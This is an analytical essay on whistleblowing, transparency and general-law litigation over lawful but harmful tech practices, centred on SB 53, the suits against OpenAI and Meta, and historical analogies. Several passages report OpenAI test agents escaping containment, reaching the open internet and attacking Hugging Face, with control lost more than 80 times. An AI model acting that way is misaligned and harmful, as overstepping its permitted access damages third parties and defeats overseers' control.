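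The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier AI said that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may clearly be risky yet break no existing law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this point. The group suggested protecting a broader range of good-faith reports, as in cybersecurity.

Older safety fields already collect reports of hazards that involve no violation. Since the 1970s, NASA has taken confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about hazards and near misses, including those in which everyone followed procedure. Bullock and Arnold point out that a federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Such reports are useful because a confusing instruction can cause an accident even when everybody obeys it. If reviewers had checked OpenAI's handling of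 the Tumbler Ridge account only for violations, they could have stopped after finding that no law required a report. They would have had no reason to examine the test of target, means and timing.

Supporters of a harm test answer the complaint about vague standards by pointing to the law for federal employees. These employees have long been protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, and courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would extend this standard to AI workers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had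 foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them.

They prefer this standard to SB 53's, which applies to danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or injured 35 people, too few to qualify. Meta's rule on romantic chats with children would not qualify either, however many children it affected, because the harm would not come from a single incident of a listed kind. SB 53's definition gives companies some of the certainty they asked for, but it excludes most of the harm that recent AI disclosures have revealed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the protections only a partial success, though it credits the law with greatly increasing the number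 of safety issues that employees can report.

The statistics in favour of whistleblowing are less helpful when the harm is lawful. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers bring to light 40% of fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. Bullock and Arnold note that the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But fraud is illegal, and the commission pays for help in enforcing the law. These figures are good evidence that insiders know things that officials don't, but they don't show whether officials can do much with a report of something lawful.

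### Why disclosure may not be enough

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions the assumption that people who can see how a system works can therefore govern it. The paper is conceptual, with no new data, and sets out ten limits of transparency. It is about algorithms, and some of the limits are technical, such as engineers' difficulty in explaining their own models, but others apply equally well to a company's written rules.

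One view is that exposure depends on shame, which has little effect on an organisation powerful enough to ignore it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, whose trade has so far survived demands for openness. If a bad practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also draw on a distinction between soft accountability, where an organisation has to answer for its conduct, and hard accountability, where someone can punish it or demand compensation. Reuters got Meta to answer questions and delete a passage, but a news agency cannot impose a penalty.

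Transparency also makes work for individuals, who must find the information, understand it and have some means of acting on it. OpenAI left all of that to its users with its help article on model training. A disclosure can also go out of date, as the leaked copy of Meta's standards did when the company revised them.

A later paper, *Transparent to whom*, adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Under SB 53, the main audience for a developer's assessments of internal risk is the Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries in confidence. This amounts to scrutiny only if the office has people who can spot a poor assessment.

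Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* makes a similar criticism of the statute itself, SB 53. It rates the law on ten principles. Security, transparency and cooperation score highest, at partial, the second-highest of four levels. Safety and accountability are among five principles rated vague, because the law neither forbids the release of a dangerous model nor requires an independent audit. Explainability and data stewardship are rated absent. The analysis concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

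This verdict is somewhat harsh. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so its intentions are binding to some extent. And a law about catastrophes was unlikely to score well on data stewardship, which partly measures the treatment of intellectual property in training data. The point about safety is stronger, because a developer can publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model without violating SB 53.

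California has already considered a law with substantive limits. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of large models while ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting. Such limits also make the problem of fair notice worse. "Unreasonable risk" is among the phrases Hedger attacked in New York, and a company that misjudges it could lose the right to sell its product. Canada's Bill C-34 has a similar difficulty because it would impose a duty to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder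 of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details.

Anthropic offered a more modest defence of disclosure when it supported SB 53. It argued that, without a legal requirement, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law burdened it less than it might burden a newcomer, but the argument is sound. A disclosure rule can stop companies from becoming more secretive even if it doesn't make their models safe. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53.

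### What all sides accept

The disagreement is narrower than it appears in the letters to governors. The business groups that opposed SB 53 did not object to protecting employees who report crimes. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American law protect disclosures to the public. International guidelines protect such disclosures when the danger is grave or urgent, but Ganz and Koch consider that protection unprecedented in the United States. Bullock and Arnold approve of limiting protection to reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor. So even these proposals would not have protected an employee who gave Meta's chatbot standards to Reuters.

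Diab and Van Dort also agree that experts should be involved. Diab wants clinicians and police to help write companies' protocols, and Van Dort wants experts to screen reports. Ganz and Koch say that a whistleblower law needs an agency with the power to act on the reports it receives, and critics of transparency make a similar argument. Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can provide insight and may sometimes be necessary.

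### The questions that divide them

Whether employees need a separate test of harm depends largely on whether the practice is really lawful. California's general whistleblower statute protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken, even if a court later disagrees. The more often old laws on negligence or consumer protection turn out to cover new AI practices, the less an employee needs a separate test. If those laws rarely apply, protecting only reports of violations leaves many disclosures of harm unprotected.

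People also disagree about whether exposure changes what companies do. OpenAI rewrote its threshold after Tumbler Ridge, which suggests that publicity can work, but eight people had died and ministers were demanding answers. OpenAI made no comparable change after the Project Lily leak. The case for new substantive limits is weaker if companies usually correct a practice once it becomes public, and stronger if they correct only what embarrasses them most or quietly go back to the old practice.

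Another question is who may reveal a lawful practice, and to whom. SB 53's new protection covers employees whose job involves addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it excludes outside testers and workers like those who read prompts for Project Lily. Journalists and researchers who open test accounts owe the company no loyalty as employees, but they may break its terms of use.

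A duty to report could cover actual injuries, near misses, or practices that nobody has yet connected to an injury. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. This change reduces the large number of reports that businesses fear, but the state may learn of a weakness only after it has hurt someone.

Finally, an auditor needs a standard to test against. The law is the clearest one but may not cover the practice. A company's own rules are more detailed, but the company can write them to suit itself. A standard based on harm avoids both problems, though it requires the auditor to make judgements that the company will dispute. The choice of standard can decide the result. An auditor who checked Meta's chatbots against the company's own content standards in early 2025 would have judged a romantic conversation with a child acceptable.

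## Whether the practice was lawful after all

An organisation whose practice is exposed often says it broke no law, and testing that claim can take years. In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about two surveillance programmes. In one, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, covering who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In the other, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it obtained the emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate warrant for each person. President Barack Obama and intelligence officials defended both programmes as lawful, saying that Congress had authorised them and judges supervised them. The officials turned out to be wrong about the phone records and mostly right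 about Section 702.

The government based the phone programme on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records "relevant to an authorized investigation". It argued that nearly every call record in the country was relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to trace a suspect's contacts. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had accepted this reading repeatedly since 2006, in secret and after hearing only the government's side.

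In January 2014 three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, rejected the government's reading of Section 215. They found that the phone records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The other two members thought the government's reading was reasonable. A federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority in ACLU v. Clapper on May 7, 2015, holding that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized". The government argued that Congress had endorsed its reading by renewing Section 215. The judges replied that Congress could not have approved a programme that many of its members did not know about.

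The leak had made this lawsuit possible. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could show that the government was collecting its phone records, because it was a Verizon customer and Snowden had leaked a court order to Verizon.

Section 702 fared better. The oversight board concluded in July 2014 that the statute clearly authorised the core of the programme, though some features came close to being unconstitutional. Appeals courts have since upheld the collection itself. The FBI's practice of searching the collected messages for Americans' communications has been the main legal weakness. In United States v. Hasbajrami, a trial judge ruled in December 2024 that such searches had violated the Constitution.

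The phone programme had therefore been unlawful all along, even though a court kept approving it. But the case is an imperfect guide to AI companies, because a government agency generally needs legal authority for what it does, while a company may do anything the law does not forbid. The NSA lost once the judges read its authority narrowly. If an AI company has broken no specific rule, its critics must find a general law broad enough to cover what it did.

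### Unfair without being forbidden

California's Unfair Competition Law is one of the broadest laws of its kind. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three.

A practice is unlawful if it violates another law, which the plaintiff can then enforce through this one. In a suit described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, because it uses clinical empathy and open-ended prompts to change how users feel and behave. If a court agreed, an old licensing rule would cover a product its drafters did not foresee. McGuireWoods calls the legal theories in this and similar cases untested.

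A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money.

Unfairness is the hardest to define. In the leading case, Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company (1999), Los Angeles Cellular, one of two licensed networks in its area, sold mobile phones below cost to win subscribers. Independent shops that relied on phone sales could not compete. A separate statute banned some below-cost sales, but only if the seller meant to injure competitors, and the trial court found no such intent. California's Supreme Court held that the shops could still argue that the practice was unfair.

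The court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct if a statute expressly permits it or bars lawsuits over it. Lawyers call such a provision a safe harbour. The court stressed that a legislature does not create one merely by failing to ban something. Von Wright's distinction between strong and weak permission therefore affects whether a plaintiff can sue. SB 53 requires AI companies to take some precautions, but that does not mean it approves everything else they do, though a company might claim it as a safe harbour.

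The other limit is that judges may not simply apply their own ideas of fairness. In a suit between competitors, the practice must threaten a breach of antitrust law, violate the policy or spirit of that law, or otherwise significantly harm competition. The court left open what consumers must prove, and lower courts have since used several tests. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to point to a policy written into a constitution, statute or regulation.

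The choice of test matters for the recent AI disclosures. Meta's rule allowing romantic chats with children would probably fail either test. Project Lily, in which contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts, is harder to judge. Human review can make the chatbot better, which counts in the project's favour when a court weighs harms against benefits. A plaintiff who had to cite a policy written into law could use the right to privacy in California's constitution, and OpenAI would answer that its help article had told users about the practice.

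### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, which California wrote for companies like OpenAI.

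The deception claim is the more familiar of the two. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company actually removed safeguards from the models it was testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. A company's policy may have no legal force, but a company that tells the public it takes a precaution and then doesn't can break the law by making that statement, even if skipping the precaution is lawful.

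To win on deception, the state has to match particular statements to particular failures. OpenAI could argue that it described its general practice honestly and that the failures were lapses. Bonta's best answer is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count alone doesn't show how serious each incident was. The state may not know, since Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

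The older purpose of public nuisance is to let officials stop something that harms a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river, even if no regulation covers it. In California the interference must affect a considerable number of people and be both substantial and unreasonable. The civil code also has its own safe harbour, because nothing done under the express authority of a statute counts as a nuisance.

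Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches beyond land and water. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint. Decades earlier, when selling the paint was legal, they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes despite knowing of the danger to children. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of lawful products.

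The California precedent helps Bonta because he can quote nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But in the paint case, the lead paint was still on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas much of the harm Bonta describes is a risk to anyone with an internet-connected computer. No court has yet decided whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance on that basis.

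*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the $2,500 figure, because one misleading statement might count once, or once for every Californian who saw it.

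In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found in their own models. He also pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions. The comparison with other labs may help against the nuisance claim, if it shows that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably. It doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people, and promising the public that containment worked was even riskier if the problem is unsolved.

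Other plaintiffs are using the same general laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June over deceptive practices and public nuisance, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing over harm from ChatGPT. In November, four non-profit groups jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies only on that statute. The groups quote the companies' own warnings that AI could cause catastrophe and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it.

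Unlike Bonta, the non-profits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that voters added to the Unfair Competition Law for private plaintiffs in 2004. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The non-profits will probably need an argument of this kind, since the most serious harm they describe has not happened.

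### British Columbia and the duty to warn

The lack of a Canadian duty to report threats may matter less in a California court because of a 1969 murder in Berkeley. Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him when he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

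People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because they have a special relationship with their patients. A therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

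No statute had required a warning. Critics told the court that therapists could not predict violence reliably and that patients would stop confiding in them, much as Diab now argues about chatbots. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult but required only the skill of a reasonable therapist.

British Columbia and the school board at Tumbler Ridge rely on this case in a complaint they filed against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. They want to recover the cost of policing, health care, demolishing the school and building a new one. In its earlier suits over tobacco and opioids, the province could rely on statutes written to let it recover public money. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), it has no such statute this time and relies on California's common law.

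Sharma, a security and AI governance analyst, goes through the claims and identifies what no court has tested in each. A selection shows how much they ask of older law:

| Claim | What the province alleges | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Leaders overruled staff who recommended a report | Whether a duty like the one in Tarasoff extends to an AI provider |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse | Whether a chatbot is the kind of thing one can negligently entrust, as one might a car |
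| Aiding and abetting | Continued supply amounted to substantial help | Whether OpenAI had actual knowledge and intent |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats, then did it carelessly | Whether the authorities or the public relied on it |

California law poses a difficulty for the failure-to-warn claim. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's old test was stricter in some ways, but it also required the user to discuss a target. If the shooter's chats from June 2025 described gun violence without identifying a victim, even a therapist might have owed no duty to warn. The province could reply that the 1985 limit protects therapists and not software companies, but it would then be arguing for a heavier duty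 on a company than on therapists, who know their patients far better than the company knows its users.

The negligent undertaking claim could also discourage the behaviour the province wants. A company that never looked for violent threats would have no reviewers to overrule and no public promise to break. Courts have long faced this problem, since someone who starts a rescue can owe more care than someone who walks past. But AI companies can change their monitoring policies quickly, and their lawyers will notice which policies lead to lawsuits.

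By September 22, OpenAI had not responded to the merits of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases, of which Sharma counts 38 in that court alone. The company says it will do so in the appropriate forum, which it argues is British Columbia. If a judge sends the cases there, the plaintiffs will have to argue under Canadian negligence law, and that ruling will not settle whether OpenAI did anything unlawful. Much also depends on evidence that the province does not yet have, and it plans to amend its complaint when it gets the chat logs.

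### New Mexico's verdicts against Meta

New Mexico has taken these legal theories furthest. It sued Meta under the state's consumer protection and public nuisance laws over harm to children on Meta's platforms. Meta denied the claims and argued before trial that federal law protected it from liability for what users post, but a judge let the case proceed.

A jury awarded New Mexico $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). A judge then decided the nuisance claim on August 6, 2026, and ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million programme for the youth mental health crisis (Lopez, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory'*, 2026). The judge found that Meta had helped to fuel the crisis, and the money is for treatment and prevention (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico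 court*, 2026).

The ruling also required new safeguards for children. In it, the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison fits the history of nuisance law, in which a lawful factory could still have to stop poisoning its neighbours. Other courts may reject the comparison, because smoke harms people whatever they do, while children use social media in different ways and have other sources of distress.

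In a separate case, jurors found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times by misleading Facebook users about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. At up to $5,000 a violation, the penalty came to about $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion on October 21. The reduced penalty is about $570 for each violation.

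These cases are good evidence that general laws against deception and nuisance can apply to a technology company's ordinary practices, but weaker evidence that they apply to Meta's chatbot standards. The emails about romance chatbots became public through the child safety suit, but the verdict and the nuisance order concerned what Meta's apps did to children's mental health and what the company had hidden about it. Neither established that it was illegal to write a rule allowing a chatbot to flirt with a child.

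### Is it fair to judge the conduct afterwards?

A company that checked the law and found no rule against its plan can reasonably object when a jury later calls the plan unfair. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 made this objection about one statute, but it is stronger against terms like "unreasonable" and "nuisance", which can cover almost anything. Jurors also know the outcome when they judge the company's decision. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24% of the people who judged the risk of a flood in advance wanted the city to pay for a precaution. Of those who were told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, although they had been instructed to ignore hindsight.

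Large penalties make the unfairness worse. A judge who can choose between $219 billion and $25 billion for the same conduct has wide discretion, and no company could have confidently predicted either figure from the statute.

Bonta replies that new technology has never been exempt. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he said at a press conference, adding that nobody should build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards (quoted in Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). In January 2025 he had warned businesses that existing laws applied to AI, as Clough (2025) reported in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*. That warning makes it hard for a company to claim surprise at being sued, but it is too general to tell engineers how to build a test environment.

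History mostly supports Bonta. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. A radio would have given their crews the weather forecast, but hardly any tug owners supplied one and no law required it. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions. Iowa took the opposite approach to hatcheries, letting the industry's custom decide what was legal. The Hooper ruling weakens OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem, if the state can show what a more careful lab would have done.

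A closer precedent is Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's computers three times, and the commission called its poor security an unfair practice. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. The appeals court answered that the company was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, and that it could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in. OpenAI may face the same argument if the state proves that agents had escaped before July.

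The objection is weakest against claims of deception, since a company knows what it has promised and can check whether the promise is true. It is stronger against claims of nuisance or unfairness, where a careful company might still guess wrong. Among remedies, it is strongest against heavy penalties for past conduct and much weaker against an order to change future conduct. In the phone records case, the court found that the NSA had exceeded its authority, but no official was penalized for relying on the secret rulings.

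A court order governing future conduct has to be specific, however. In 2018 another federal appeals court struck down an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to keep a "reasonable" data security programme, because the company could not tell how to comply. Bonta would face the same difficulty if he won, because a California judge would have to spell out how OpenAI must contain and monitor its models, and SB 53 largely leaves that to developers.

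## Does exposing a lawful practice change it?

Lawsuits like Bonta's take years and may fail, so people who disclose a lawful practice often hope that publicity alone will end it. Sometimes legislators respond with a new law, or the organisation changes the practice voluntarily. At other times nothing changes, or the industry retaliates against the people who exposed it. AI disclosures are too recent to show which outcome is most common, but there is a longer record of disclosures about farming and tax.

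### Male chicks after the hatchery video

The 2009 video from Iowa changed little at first. Hy-Line said it was investigating "the entire situation", according to CBS News' *Group*, but grinding male chicks was lawful and the company kept doing it. The warning label that campaigners wanted never became standard on American egg cartons. In Scoop's *Video Shows Price of Cheap Eggs*, the egg producers' spokesman said "we can find no market, no need" for the male chicks and offered them to anyone who needed them.

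In 2016 the United Egg Producers promised to end the killing by 2020, or as soon as an affordable alternative was available. None was available by 2020. In December 2024, another Hy-Line hatchery in Iowa started using a machine that determines a chick's sex inside the egg. The machine shines light through the shell to detect the colour of the embryo's feathers, which differs between males and females in breeds that lay brown eggs. It cannot determine the sex of chicks from breeds that lay white eggs, and most American eggs are white. The company in the video did change its practice, but it took 15 years and did so for only a minority of its trade.

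Germany's Animal Welfare Act forbids harming an animal without a reasonable ground. In 2013 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia told local authorities to stop hatcheries from killing male chicks, and the hatcheries sued. The Federal Administrative Court held in June 2019 that the chicks' lack of commercial value was not in itself a reasonable ground, but it let the killing continue until hatcheries had a practical alternative.

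A method for sexing eggs before they hatch was almost ready. The company Seleggt had found a way to make a tiny hole in the shell with a laser and test a drop of fluid for a female hormone, and Berlin supermarkets had sold eggs from the resulting hens since November 2018. Germany's parliament banned the killing of male chicks from January 1, 2022, at an expected cost of a cent or two per egg. The same law would have banned killing embryos from the seventh day of incubation, starting in 2024. Hardly any method worked that early on a commercial scale, so in 2023 parliament moved the limit to the thirteenth day. France introduced its own ban in 2023 but exempted white-egg breeds whose male chicks become food for zoo animals.

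There is no good evidence that the Iowa video led to either ban. The French campaign group L214 released its own hatchery footage in 2014, and Germans had been arguing about the practice for years. Exposure probably helped keep the practice under debate until engineers had developed an alternative. The bans apply only within each country, so a German egg farmer can still buy hens from a country where hatcheries kill the males.

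### Shoppers, trust and laws against filming

The Iowa campaigners thought many consumers would reject the grinder if they knew about it. The closest test of this idea is in *Impacts of animal well-being and welfare media on meat demand*, where Tonsor and Olynk (2011) counted articles on animal welfare in major American publications each quarter from 1982 to 2008 and estimated whether demand for beef, pork and poultry changed with the number of articles.

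In the study, coverage of animal welfare had a small effect on demand for meat. When the number of articles on pig welfare rose by 1%, demand for pork fell by 0.0146% over that quarter and the next, according to *Summary*, a post about the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. The corresponding fall for chicken and turkey was 0.0198%, and there was no direct effect on beef. If these ratios hold for larger changes, doubling the coverage would reduce demand for pork or poultry by only 1 to 2%. The lost sales did not go to competing meats, so some people seem to have bought less meat overall.

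The articles were about animal welfare in general, so the study cannot isolate the effect of exposing lawful practices. The results also depend on how one measures coverage. In an earlier version of the study, Tonsor, Olynk and Wolf (2009) built their index of articles differently and reached different conclusions about how long the effect lasted and whether it spread to other meats. They also found that articles citing consumer groups affected demand more than those citing the government or the livestock industry, which should encourage campaigners a little. But a producer would compare the lost sales with the cost of farming differently, and Tonsor and Olynk acknowledge in a fact sheet that this comparison had not yet been made. If the loss is 1%, keeping the old practice will often be cheaper.

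Farm groups nevertheless took undercover filming seriously enough to fight it. In 2012, after a run of videos from Iowa farms, the state made it a crime to lie to get a job at one while intending to do something the owner had not authorised. Legislators restricted the people who made the videos but took no action on the grinder. Several other states passed what critics call "ag-gag" laws against undercover investigations, though courts have since struck some of them down.

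Robbins, Franks and colleagues (2016), in *Awareness of ag-gag laws erodes trust in farmers*, tested whether this strategy might backfire. They studied 716 American adults, according to Modern Farmer's *New Study Finds “Ag-Gag” Laws Erode Trust in Farmers* (2016). Some participants read an explanation of the laws and a control group read a description of hay. Those who read about the laws rated their trust in farmers about 20% lower, the radio station KMJ reported, and the drop appeared among people of different political views. The average fell from slight trust to slight distrust. Those who read about the laws were also more likely to support animal welfare regulations.

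However, hay is a very neutral comparison. Participants might have lost just as much trust after reading about any unpopular farm policy, so the experiment doesn't prove that secrecy caused the loss. It also measured opinions immediately after people read about the laws, which few people do outside a study. Only 9% of the group that read about the laws had heard of them before, according to Faunalytics' *Ag-Gag Laws And Public Trust*. Robbins argued in Hoard's Dairyman's *Ag-gag laws reduce trust in farmers* (2016) that even bills that never pass can get significant public attention, which is hard to reconcile with the 9%. An industry that restricts filming may therefore lose only a little public trust, and it could be better off overall if the videos stop.

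### Secret tax deals

In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of confidential letters in which Luxembourg's tax office had agreed in advance how it would tax particular companies. The accountancy firm PwC had obtained these rulings for more than 300 clients, and some companies paid less than 1% on profits they had moved to Luxembourg. The disclosure became known as LuxLeaks. Much of the anger was about the fact that Luxembourg's law allowed such rulings.

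EU governments agreed on a response within a year. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2015/2376* (2015), national tax authorities must automatically tell each other about rulings with cross-border effects. Each authority had previously largely decided for itself whether a ruling was relevant to another country. The exchange happens every six months and began in 2017, according to PwC's *European Council agrees on automatic information exchange on tax rulings*. It also covered rulings from the previous five years, although those from 2012 and 2013 were included only if they were still in effect at the start of 2014. Luxembourg had to agree to the directive because EU tax laws need the approval of every member state.

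The directive changed who learns about tax rulings, though the public still cannot read them. It did not change what a ruling may grant, and its preamble confirms that taxpayers are "entitled to rely on" their rulings as long as they presented the facts accurately and keep to the terms.

The European Commission also challenged some of the deals, ordering Luxembourg to recover tax from Fiat, Amazon and Engie because it considered their tax rulings illegal state aid. It lost all three cases in the EU's top court in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile, Luxembourg had prosecuted the people behind the leak, including Raphaël Halet, the source in the case where dissenting judges worried about legal certainty.

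It is hard to say how much the exchange of rulings has achieved. EU auditors found that member states do few quality checks on the information they exchange about potentially harmful cross-border tax arrangements, and make little use of what they receive, according to eucrim's *ECA Report*. The finding concerns such arrangements in general, and the exchange of rulings may work better. But if tax officials don't use the rulings they receive, exchanging them has achieved little.

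The Panama Papers, which journalists began publishing on April 3, 2016, allow a more precise measurement because the news hit many companies at once. The files came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) traced 338 listed companies in the files and found that they lost $174 billion in market value around the leak. According to a summary published by PRI, an investor network, this was a fall of 0.9% relative to other companies, and it came from companies whose offshore activities had been both extensive and hidden. Afterwards the exposed companies avoided less tax and sold less in countries with a reputation for corruption.

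This is better evidence than most that exposure changes behaviour, but only part of it concerns lawful conduct. The companies had used their offshore vehicles to finance corruption and take money from shareholders, as well as to avoid tax. Investors may have worried more about prosecution than embarrassment. An AI company whose lawful practice is leaked faces less risk of prosecution, so its share price would probably fall less, if at all.

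### From Grok to the ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic nude image. Koever (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that such apps had spread for years, had caused repeated scandals and had become usable even by children. None of these scandals led to an EU ban.

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that they made at least 6,700 between January 5 and 6, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at three million in less than two weeks, as reported in Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on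 AI nudity-generating apps* (2026). That would be more than 200,000 a day, so the two groups were probably counting different things. Many of the pictures were public on X, so exposing the practice didn't require a leaked document.

Much of what users did was already illegal. Child sexual abuse material was a crime throughout the EU, and many member states banned sharing intimate images without consent. European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as telling reporters, "This is illegal. This is appalling." By March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into Grok images.

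However, the Commission told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that month that it had concluded the AI Act did not ban systems that generate child abuse material or sexual deepfakes, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, could apply to Grok because X had built it into a large platform, but not to a nudification app sold separately.

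National laws also differed. In Germany, making a sexual deepfake was not yet a crime in itself, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*. But a Dutch court ordered xAI to disable the app in the Netherlands months before the EU ban began. The AI Act did not forbid nudification systems until December 2026, though other laws could, depending on the country, the image and how the company offered the tool.

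xAI made some changes without waiting for a new law. It restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked it for all users in places where such images were illegal. AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions. A company acting mainly out of embarrassment would presumably have blocked the feature everywhere, so the threat of enforcement probably mattered more.

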